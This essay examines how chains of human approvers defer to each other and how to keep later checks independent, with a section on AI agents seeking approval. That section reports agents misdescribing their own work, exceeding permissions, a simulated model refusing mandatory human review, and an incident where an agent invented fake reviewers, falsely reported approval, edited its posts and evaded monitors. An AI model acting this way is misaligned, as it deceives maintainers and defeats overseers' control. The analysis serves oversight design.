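Technology companies often need a standard-setting organisation to endorse their technology before others will build on it. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested the forum-shopping model on nearly 60 such organisations, using their websites and records as well as surveys and interviews. If users allow for an organisation's friendliness, technologies that look stronger should go to friendlier organisations. If users were completely fooled, every owner should choose the friendliest organisation available, whatever the technology's quality.

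The results fit the model in which users allow for friendliness. Organisations that were friendlier to technology owners asked them for fewer concessions. These organisations also tended to work in more mature fields, and Chiao and colleagues treated maturity as a sign that a standard was more attractive. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger where many organisations worked in the same field. Chiao and colleagues had predicted this, because an organisation with few rivals can set its own terms. A friendly one can then demand large concessions, while one that favours users may ask for less to attract stronger technologies.

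This is only indirect evidence about how people read an endorsement. Chiao and colleagues compared different organisations, not how the same technology fared at a friendly one and a tough one, and a field's maturity is a rough measure of quality. Mature fields could also have friendlier organisations for other reasons, such as established patent owners having more influence over the rules. Two of the three researchers had built the model they were testing.

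Companies that adopt a technical standard also have much more reason to learn a certifier's habits than most approvers have to learn a colleague's, because they may invest a lot of money in the technology and the certifier's rules are often public. A release manager with a queue of changes may never have wondered why a programmer asked one colleague for approval and not another.

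## AI systems that seek human approval

The proposer in the software company could be an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that writes code usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a person must approve before it becomes part of the product. If the agent is a better programmer than its reviewers, they will often be unable to check its claims in the time they have, so they will depend more on what it tells them and on one another's verdicts.

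Such an agent could have several advantages over a human proposer. It may write every summary the approvers read, know how each has decided in the past, tailor its arguments to each, submit many requests at once, and misreport earlier approvals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

### One author for every summary

In an earlier example, the team lead and the security reviewer missed the same faults because both relied on a misleading summary. An AI agent could write the code, an explanation for the team lead, security notes for the reviewer and release notes for the release manager. If the agent has misunderstood the code, the same mistake can appear in all of these documents, even though they look like the separate sources of information that Watson and Sides recommend. Even an honest agent can cause this problem. If it wrongly concludes that another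 system blocks repeated password guesses, it will tell all three approvers so.

The summary also affects which parts of the work an approver looks at. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a reviewer who sees passing tests and a short list of changed lines. The record may not show whether this reviewer saw the agent's riskiest decisions.

There is some evidence that advanced models misdescribe their own work. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some of these tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside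 tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and neither describes the tests or reports how often the model failed them. They give a reason to doubt an agent's account of its own work, but they don't show that a false account won anyone's approval. An agent that acts without permission bypasses the approvers, which is a different problem from winning their permission unfairly. The idea that a model would write a different misleading summary for each approver remains conjecture.

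### Knowing and persuading the approvers

An AI system with access to the company's records could work out which of two reviewers is easier to satisfy, while a programmer may have only a hunch. In the earlier example, a lenient approver passed 77.5% of proposals and a strict one 45%. If the system saw only 20 past decisions from each, the lenient approver would have passed more proposals about 98% of the time.

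Review records for open-source software are often public. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 16,895 human reviews of AI-written code that lists the reviewer, outcome and time of each review. An agent could use such records to find out who approves most readily, but whether one would choose its approvers this way is conjecture.

There is much more evidence that AI systems can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on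 a neutral topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising with the AI and studying its replies did not improve significantly.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. How much they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion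 as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. The result matters for approvals because it shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

A security reviewer can run the code to see whether an attack works, while someone taking a paid survey has no such test for an opinion about policy. The reviewer also has to answer for the decision. Knowing more about the topic gave participants only limited protection, since the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months, but that is too late if a company ships the code on the day it is approved.

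None of the experiments involved a chain of approvers. The AI systems did better on all ten topics and with nearly every group of participants, so an AI may not need to tailor its case to each person. A long message full of claims may be enough, though a tailored case might work better still.

### Many requests at once

An approval chain that lets through one in every 1,000 faulty changes looks safe when people submit the changes, because a programmer who submitted one faulty change a week would take about 19 years to reach 1,000. A group of AI agents that submitted 200 a day would reach 1,000 in five days, with about a 63% chance that at least one got through. The company would have refused nearly all of them, and those refusals should alarm it well before the fifth day, as long as somebody is looking at the requests together.

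Heavy use of agents could also overload approvers. A reviewer with six hours a day for reviews can spend half an hour on each of 12 changes, but only six minutes on each of 60. In the records that Yu and colleagues analysed, the typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so the rise suggests growing queues but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The idea that an agent would flood approvers on purpose is conjecture.

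### Growing trust in AI-written code

Yu and colleagues studied whether people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. Their data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents. A review could end in approval, a request for changes or comments alone, so a low approval rate doesn't mean reviewers rejected most of the code.

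Across ten groups of reviews, ordered by how many the reviewer had already done, approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

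Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have had many good experiences start approving by reflex. But they had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025. If the later code was better, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

Other results in the study don't settle whether the reviewers changed or the agents improved. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written changes rose. This is evidence against a general drop in standards, but it would also be expected if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not. Among people who reviewed the work of more than one agent, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and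 Devin. Three companies' agents would be somewhat unlikely to improve equally, so this suggests a change in the reviewers, although the comparison is small.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the fall in comments, which they think is larger than justified trust would produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because approving a change takes less explanation than asking for a new version, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read just as carefully. A reviewer who has correctly learned that an agent makes few mistakes also has good reason to search less, as the earlier calculations about deference showed.

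Whatever the cause, this is trust that grows as a reviewer sees one change after another from the same agent. Yu and colleagues did not study a different kind, the trust that passes between the stages of a sign-off chain.

Growing leniency in a first reviewer could combine with deference from a later one. Suppose the team lead reviews the agent's code every day and gradually becomes lenient, while the security reviewer rarely sees it and still takes the team lead's approval as a sign of a careful check. The agent then has a lenient first approver without having to look for one.

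### Past approvals as an argument against more checks

An agent could also cite its good record to argue that a human check is unnecessary. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, give an example from a simulation. They trained AI models on different sets of principles and tested whether the models would give up powers when asked. One set drew on Aristotle's ethics and encouraged independence and a sense of self-worth. Another taught the model to see itself as subordinate to people.

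In the example, a model trained on the first set works for an imaginary law firm. It decides which documents are privileged, meaning the firm may withhold them from the other side in a lawsuit. Junior lawyers check about 2% of its decisions each week and agree with 99.1% of them. A second AI model, playing a partner at the firm, suggests having a person approve every decision before the documents go out. The first model replies that 99.1% agreement shows human review would hardly change the results. When the partner says the check may become compulsory, the model refuses to comply. It later says it would push for a way to let urgent documents skip the check.

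The argument is weaker than the 99.1% agreement rate suggests. One case in the scenario had 412,000 documents, so disagreement on 0.9% of them would affect about 3,700. If only 1% of documents were privileged, a system that marked none as privileged would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of how serious the remaining mistakes are.

This is a single conversation, chosen as an illustration. Del Pinal and colleagues put the 99.1% figure in the model's instructions, and the simulated partner asked the model to argue against review. They deliberately gave the partner a weak reason for wanting the extra check, and their scoring counts resistance whether or not it is justified. The example shows that a model can use past agreement to argue against human sign-off, but not how often models would do so in real work.

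### An invented reviewer

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had tried to deceive real people during one of its evaluations. The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to prevent cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

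In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being alert.

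Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces more details from AISI's technical report. The agent seems to have mistakenly believed that the project was connected with its task. After someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also left a message for other AI agents that falsely described the change as approved and was made to look as if an automated system had written it. AISI's staff rewrote and anonymised the published comments, as WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) points out, so their exact wording is not evidence.

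An AI agent has misreported an earlier approval to someone who had to make a decision. Simulated tests suggest that the problem was not limited to one model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's tests of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. That model completed a similar attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes posted comments from fake accounts, and in some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and AISI said the model may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation.

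None of these cases shows an AI system getting a proposal through a chain of human approvers by winning over the most lenient one first. In the real incident, Mythos 5 invented a favourable reviewer because it had not won over a real one. The full strategy is still conjecture, but there is evidence for several parts of it. Approvers probably differ in leniency, a visible approval can weaken later checks, and AI agents have faked approvals.

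### Strategy and habit

An agent could come to favour lenient reviewers without planning to. Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it each time someone approves its work, and the agent at first picks reviewers at random. It earns more reward when it picks a lenient one, so training strengthens that choice. The agent doesn't need to identify this reviewer as lenient or predict that an early approval will influence the others. Training could also favour confident summaries over frank ones if confident summaries win more approvals.

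An agent with a deliberate strategy would work out how one approval will affect the next approver and choose the order for that reason. To distinguish this from a habit, the company could hide earlier verdicts, make every approver inspect the change in full, and tell the agent about both measures. The order would then make no difference to whether the change passed. An agent with a strategy should stop favouring a particular first reviewer, while one with a habit would probably keep going to the same reviewer first until further training changed its behaviour.

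Mythos 5 planned at least part of its deception. Willison reproduces a summary of its reasoning, in which it decides to delay the second account's comment so that the support will look independent. It is less clear whether the model understood that it was deceiving a real person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation for AISI's follow-up to the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack every time, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling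 it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people, though the result depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. An approver who asks an agent whether an action is permitted may therefore get the right answer without affecting what the agent does next.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues say the evidence supports the idea of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach to a task is acceptable. They suggest its safety training may work less well during long, difficult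 tasks than when it answers direct questions, but they would need to know more about the training to test this.

The behaviour therefore doesn't fit completely into either category. The model planned individual steps to complete its task, but its readiness to ignore evidence that it was harming people may have come from training. Neither AISI report shows that rewards for approved work were the cause.

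Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the model's problems and use training that rewards correct behaviour. The training should help if whoever gives the rewards can tell correct behaviour from a convincing account of it, but otherwise it could reward the convincing account.

### Objections

One objection is that people already do all this. They choose whom to approach first, as the negotiators and programmers described earlier did, and they invent supporters. In a case discovered in 2024, accounts widely believed to be fake had pressed the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a common compression tool, to share control of it. The person who gained control later added a hidden way for attackers to get in.

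The hazard is indeed not new, and an approval chain that stops manipulation by humans will also stop some of what an AI might try. But AI could reduce the time and effort an attack takes. The XZ Utils campaign took more than two years, whereas Mythos 5's main attempt took about a day and a half. Agents can also pass on what they have set up. AISI found that one agent left instructions for using its accounts, which later agents discovered and followed. However, the XZ Utils attacker succeeded for a while and Mythos 5 did not.

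A company can fix the order of approvals in advance, which would stop an agent from choosing a lenient first stage. But if the first approver in that order is lenient, every proposer gets the same advantage. The agent might also still choose its reviewer within a stage, or write the summary that every approver reads. A fixed order also works only if a refusal stops the change, and Jarmak warns that some systems can record a rejection without preventing the action.

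The third objection is that AI systems leave detailed logs. This is an advantage over human proposers. A company can seldom find out what a programmer said to a colleague in conversation, but it can compare what an agent told the team lead with what it told the security reviewer. After Claude models reached the open internet during four tests that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

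Logs protect a sign-off chain only if someone examines them before the action goes ahead. AISI's agents had been taking unauthorised actions for up to three days when an alert about unusual network traffic led staff to check on them. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Records that the agent can change are even less reliable. When someone challenged its code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

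## Ways to keep later checks independent

A company can hide an earlier verdict from later approvers, delay showing it to them, change who decides and in what order, limit what each approval covers, or test the approvers. These measures address different reasons why several approvers miss the same error, so the company should find out which reason applies before choosing a measure.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

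Seeing an earlier approval can make checkers search less and judge more generously. A blind check prevents both effects by hiding the approval. In the inspection experiments described earlier, second checkers searched less only when they could see a colleague's results.

In a chain that stops at the first refusal, hiding the earlier verdict achieves little, because the security reviewer can infer that any change they receive has passed the team lead. One solution is parallel review, in which every approver receives every change. In the running example, where 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, the three approvers carry out about 2,678 reviews in sequence and 3,000 in parallel. The increase is only 12% because most changes pass. If each stage refused half of what it received, parallel review would require 71% more reviews than sequential review.

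The company could instead keep the sequence and mix known faults into the reviewer's queue. The team lead approves 865 changes, of which 10 are faulty, and correctly refuses another 90. If those 90 also go to the reviewer, 100 of the reviewer's 955 changes are faulty. This is almost the same share as the team lead faced, so the reviewer has no reason to check a change less carefully just because it has reached them. The method also keeps faults from becoming rarer along the chain. Someone outside the chain has to keep a list of the refused changes so that none reaches customers, and the method fails if the reviewer learns about the refusals some other way.

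Blinding doesn't remove a common cause, such as a misleading summary that both approvers rely on.

### Recording a judgement before seeing more

Fingerprint examiners can't be completely blind, because they have to see both prints to compare them. Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which they see the prints. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) set out the method in *Context Management Toolbox*, building on an earlier proposal for DNA analysis. The examiner first studies the crime-scene mark on its own, records its features and states how confident they are. The examiner then sees the suspect's print. They may revise the first record, within limits, but must document the changes.

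An early record can be useful, as in the Mayfield case, where investigators could compare the examiner's final chart with the details he had recorded before he saw Mayfield's print.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) studied such revisions in *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*. The 170 examiners added or deleted details during the comparison in about 90% of the cases where they concluded that two prints came from the same finger. Many of these changes were probably correct, since a clear print can show an examiner where to look in a blurred one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching details during the comparison. A laboratory that keeps the markup from before and after the comparison could send cases like this for a blind check. The study does not show how many errors sequential unmasking prevents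 in real cases.

At the software company, the security reviewer would first read only the code and write down any concerns, then read the programmer's summary, and finally see the team lead's verdict. This order also reduces the influence of the summary, which did more harm than the visible verdict in the earlier example. It requires an extra record for each review and someone to control when the reviewer sees each item.

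### Reading a slide before opening the software

Some medical software works in the same order. In September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, which marks the spot on a scanned prostate biopsy that is most likely to contain cancer. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, republished in the consultancy Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes how doctors should use it.

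The pathologist examines the whole image and decides whether it shows cancer, shows no cancer or needs more information, and only then activates the software. If the software finds something suspicious on a slide that the pathologist has not called cancer, it prompts them to look again, starting at the marked spot. Because the pathologist searches first, a clean result from the software can't shorten that search, although a pathologist might still search less carefully knowing that the software will check afterwards.

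In the study that the FDA reviewed, 16 pathologists read 527 images, 171 of which showed cancer. They read each image without the software and then immediately again with it. Counting requests for more information as catches, they caught 89.5% of the cancers without the software and 96.8% with it. The share of benign images they cleared hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from requests for more information. On average, a pathologist changed the answer for about 13 cancers from "no cancer" to something else, and about 11 of those changes were to defer the diagnosis.

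These figures also give a conditional miss probability, which is rarely available: how often a cancer missed at first was missed again on a second look. On average, the pathologists first called 18 cancers benign and still called 4.7 of them (26%) benign after seeing the software's result. In a separate test, the software alone missed 5.5% of cancers, including some that it flagged but marked in the wrong place. If its misses had been unrelated to the pathologists' and they had accepted every correct mark, they would have still missed only about one of the 18. The software may miss cancers on the same slides as people do, or the pathologists may have dismissed correct marks. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different slides.

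The study did not test whether the order matters, because no group saw the software's result first. It also had no group that took a second look without the software, so some of the improvement could have come from looking twice. The FDA expected a much smaller benefit per patient, because doctors usually take several biopsies and cancer often appears in more than one.

The AI company TinyFish argues, in an undated commentary, that requiring the human answer first is binding only if the system records that unaided answer. It presents such a record as a requirement of FDA's authorisation. According to FDA's summary, however, pathologists recorded their answers on a form that was part of the study. The summary's steps for routine use require a decision before the software's result appears, but don't mention a separate record of that decision. TinyFish also cites an experiment with 350 people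 who labelled data. Suggestions from a model moved their answers towards the model's and made them more confident but not faster, which is a reason to ask for the human answer first.

### Who speaks first

In capital cases, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, heard its junior judges first so that the senior ones would not sway them. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) examines when this rule helps. In its model, experts who care only about appearing well informed speak in turn, and everyone later learns the truth. An expert whose evidence conflicts with a strong prevailing view concludes that the evidence is probably wrong and repeats the prevailing view to protect their reputation.

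Suppose a change is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A junior's evidence is right 70% of the time, and a senior's is right 80% of the time. Each expert reports their own evidence unless what they have heard is stronger. The table shows how often someone who hears all the experts will decide correctly.

| Committee | Juniors first | Seniors first | Everyone reports privately |
|---|---|---|---|
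| Two juniors and one senior | 82.6% | 80% | 82.6% |
| Two juniors and two seniors | 82.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The traditional rule of hearing juniors first works for a committee of two juniors and one senior, because if the senior speaks first, both juniors follow and their evidence is lost. The rule fails with two seniors, because two juniors who agree can lead both seniors to follow them. Under this rule, the second senior adds nothing to the committee's accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen also conclude that hearing experts in order of increasing expertise is best only under special circumstances, and they find that better experts can make herding worse. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis with a two-expert model, finds that speaking in order of seniority generally works better than the reverse, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better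 still.

Private reports do at least as well as either speaking order in the table, but they can do worse when one answer is much more likely from the start. Suppose 75% of changes are sound, and a senior and a junior advise on each. In a private report, the junior would always say "sound", because their evidence is too weak to outweigh those odds, and the decision would be right 80% of the time. If the senior speaks first, hearing "faulty" brings the odds close enough to even for the junior to report honestly, which raises overall accuracy to 84.5%. A sign-off chain can't benefit from this, because the senior's refusal ends the process before the junior speaks.

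Changing the speaking order takes almost no effort, but the case for it is mostly theoretical, and the trial with conference reviewers found no effect. Writing opinions down beforehand, as those reviewers did, may protect a junior's view better than speaking first does.

### Taking the choice away from the proposer

If the company assigns approvers, the proposer can't choose a lenient one. In the earlier example with one lenient approver among 20, random assignment lowers a faulty change's chance of passing the first stage from 60% to 12.5%.

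The assignment must also stay in place after a refusal. If the proposer can withdraw a change and resubmit it to a new randomly chosen approver, three attempts raise the chance to about 33%. A company can prevent this by sending the change back to the same person and showing the refusal to whoever is responsible for the process.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence from outside software. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements.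 Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

Random assignment works less well when few people understand the work. The company can limit the draw to qualified approvers, but if there are only two and one is lenient, a faulty change still has a 35% chance of passing. In that case, the company needs to retrain or replace the lenient approver. A fixed rule, such as choosing whoever has reviewed least that week, spreads the work more evenly than a random draw, but a proposer who understands the rule can wait to submit until it selects the approver they want.

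### Approvals that state what they cover

Later reviewers are less likely to read too much into an approval if the approver records its limits. Instead of "approved", the team lead might write "login works as intended, version 14, automated tests and manual reading, security not checked". The release manager can then see that security still needs to be checked. The approver should also name any tool or colleague they relied on, so that nobody counts the same inspection twice.

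Giving each stage its own question also reduces the temptation to copy, because the team lead's verdict doesn't answer the security reviewer's question. It helps if the stages use different methods too. Shryane (2003), in *Human error in the design of a safety-critical system*, studied the preparation of railway signalling software, which people both check and test. Someone who reads code and someone who tries to break the running program probably share fewer blind spots than two people who both read it. But if each stage has a different question, only one person looks for each kind of fault. A company most worried about security holes may still want two people to look for them, preferably in different ways.

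Watson and Sides recommend checklists that specify which values to check and from which sources. They advise keeping the lists short by leaving out low-risk items. People can start to complete a long list out of routine, without thinking.

An approval should lapse when the item changes. For code, software can enforce this by attaching the approval to a fingerprint, a short string that changes if any character of the code does.

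Cancelling approvals after every edit creates repeated work. If every spelling correction cancels three approvals, approvers will receive many harmless requests and may start to approve them by reflex. TinyFish describes a hospital where a new records system caused a sixfold increase in drug alerts that interrupted staff. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. A company could let approvals remain valid after edits that can't affect how the program runs, as long as a tool, not the proposer, decides which edits qualify.

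### Planted faults and individual feedback

Planted faults are known faults that a company adds to the ordinary queue to see whether approvers catch them. They make faults less rare and let the company measure how often each approver misses one. In the running example, a real fault reaches the release manager only about once in a year and a half. If the company plants one a week, a release manager who normally misses 10% of faults has only a one in 1,000 chance of missing the first three. So in less than a month, the company could become suspicious of a manager who approves everything.

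TinyFish sets three conditions for testing reviewers with planted items. The items must look like real work, managers must track results for each reviewer, and the tests must run continuously. TinyFish offers no data of its own, but there is some from forensic science. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020), by Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, reports that a Houston laboratory completed about 900 planted cases and that analysts recognised only 51 planted cases as tests. A laboratory can therefore disguise tests well, at least when it has staff to prepare them.

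Feedback may matter as much as the planted faults. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people miss rare targets mainly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped them keep a better threshold for reporting targets when these became rare again. In the monitoring experiments described earlier, people working with a partner also worked harder when they expected individual feedback. A company could get both benefits from a weekly session of planted faults with immediate feedback.

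Planted faults also provide known answers, which in Ye's model are the best basis for rewarding careful work. But an approver whose bonus depends only on catching these faults would do best by refusing everything, so the company must also count false rejections.

Secret tests can damage trust. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota during a dispute over research that had involved submitting deliberately flawed code without telling the reviewers. A company can avoid much of this damage by telling reviewers that tests happen but not when. It also needs a reliable way to remove any planted fault that everyone approves.

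### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require human checks on matches from high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

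The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the new date is 2 December 2027.

The Act requires the two people to verify a match "separately", which is weaker than requiring them to do it blind. The article does not forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided, and under an accompanying recital it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Both people may also see the system's proposed match before making up their minds, so a chance resemblance could mislead them both, as in the Mayfield case. An organisation that wants more protection could have each verifier describe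 the original image before seeing the match, and hide the first person's answer until the second has recorded theirs.

### What blinding costs

A later approver who can't see an earlier verdict loses information and may make a worse decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured this loss in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, where the earlier verdict came from an AI model. In their main test, about 2,000 people judged whether factual statements were true. They were right 68.9% of the time without the model's assessment and 72.3% with it. They put in roughly a tenth less effort when they could see the assessment, but the information more than made up for this.

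People still used the assessment less than they should have, mainly because they overrated their own information. Always accepting the model's answer would have been right about 73.3% of the time. The best arrangement used the model's answer when its confidence was high and gave people the remaining statements. Its accuracy was 74.9% when people could see the model's assessment and 74.7% when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hiding the assessment therefore barely reduced accuracy in the uncertain cases, where a human opinion was most useful.

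These results concern the accuracy of a single final decision, but a sign-off chain also needs its later stages to catch what earlier ones missed. If the model decided high-confidence cases alone, no human would check its mistakes in those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test designs that ask for the human judgement first. They estimated that an ideal combination of human and AI assessments would reach 75.3%, leaving little to gain. However, the people whose assessments went into that estimate had already seen the AI's assessments. They were also members of the public checking statements based on Wikipedia, and experts reviewing code might contribute more.

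Between colleagues, blinding can also hide useful warnings. The team lead may know that nobody has tested the password reset, which the security reviewer would want to know. The company could pass on doubts and test results while hiding the verdict, although the reviewer could still infer approval from a note that raises no doubts. If the reviewer records a first opinion before reading the note, the company keeps both the warning and the independent judgement, but the reviewer has to look at the work twice.

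Parallel review duplicates work. If the team lead and the reviewer each catch 90% of faults independently, they will both find the same 81 of every 100. But it can save time, since three one-day reviews take one day in parallel and three in sequence. Sequential unmasking usually takes longer, because the reviewer has to finish one judgement before starting the next.

A blind second check is easiest to justify where a mistake is hard to reverse. TinyFish suggests concentrating review on actions whose consequences can spread far before anyone can stop them. A payment or a public release would then get a blind second check, while an experiment on a private copy of the code might not need one.

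### Crediting a chain that nobody has tested

Safety analysts often have to estimate a chain's reliability without data on how much its stages depend on each other. On the THERP scale, three approvers who each miss 10% of faults could together let through as few as 0.1% or as many as 10%. Without evidence of independence, the analyst should treat the chain as a single check with the miss rate of its best stage. For security holes in the login page, that is the security reviewer's 10%, with no credit for the team lead or the release manager. This holds only if someone measured the 10% while the reviewer was working in the chain, because a reviewer who relies on the team lead may miss more than they would alone.

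The analyst can give more credit where the company can show that stages are separate. Approvers who share a summary or a tool, or who know one another's verdicts, should count as one barrier. If a second security tester works from the code alone and doesn't know the reviewer's verdict, the analyst might assume moderate or high dependence until there are test results. The combined miss rate would then be about 2.3% (moderate) or 5.5% (high), compared with 1% if the stages were independent.

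Such numbers are more useful for comparing two designs than as absolute predictions. Shryane notes that human reliability methods are better at relative estimates, and cites a comparison in which absolute estimates typically varied by a factor of ten or more between and within teams. The US nuclear regulator's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) suggests that analysts not claim a combined probability below about one in 100,000 for a set of human errors. Multiplying the miss rates of five approvers who each missed 10% would already give that figure.

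A company can plant faults to measure how often a reviewer misses what the team lead missed, instead of assuming a rate. Suppose the company plants 200 faults and the lead misses 20. The company then mixes those 20 into the reviewer's ordinary queue, and the reviewer misses five. The estimated probability that the reviewer misses a fault the lead missed is 25%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. A cautious analyst would use the upper end, which implies that the pair misses about 5% of all faults, rather than the best estimate of 2.5%.

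The planted faults also have to resemble the ones the company fears. Some should come with the kind of plausible but mistaken explanation that a programmer or an AI agent might write. If all the summaries are accurate, the company can't use the test to find out whether a misleading one would fool both approvers.

Watson and Sides recommend comparing the reliability an organisation claims for its checks with what the checks achieve, and investigating any shortfall. This matters because the evidence for checking in general is weak. A doctoral project at the University of Aberdeen aims to find out how well operational checks work under different conditions.

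To show with 95% confidence that a chain of sign-offs lets through no more than one fault in 1,000, a company would have to plant about 3,000 faults and see the chain catch every one. At one fault a week, this would take almost 58 years. Showing that the chain lets through no more than one in 20, with the same confidence and again with no misses, would take a little over a year.
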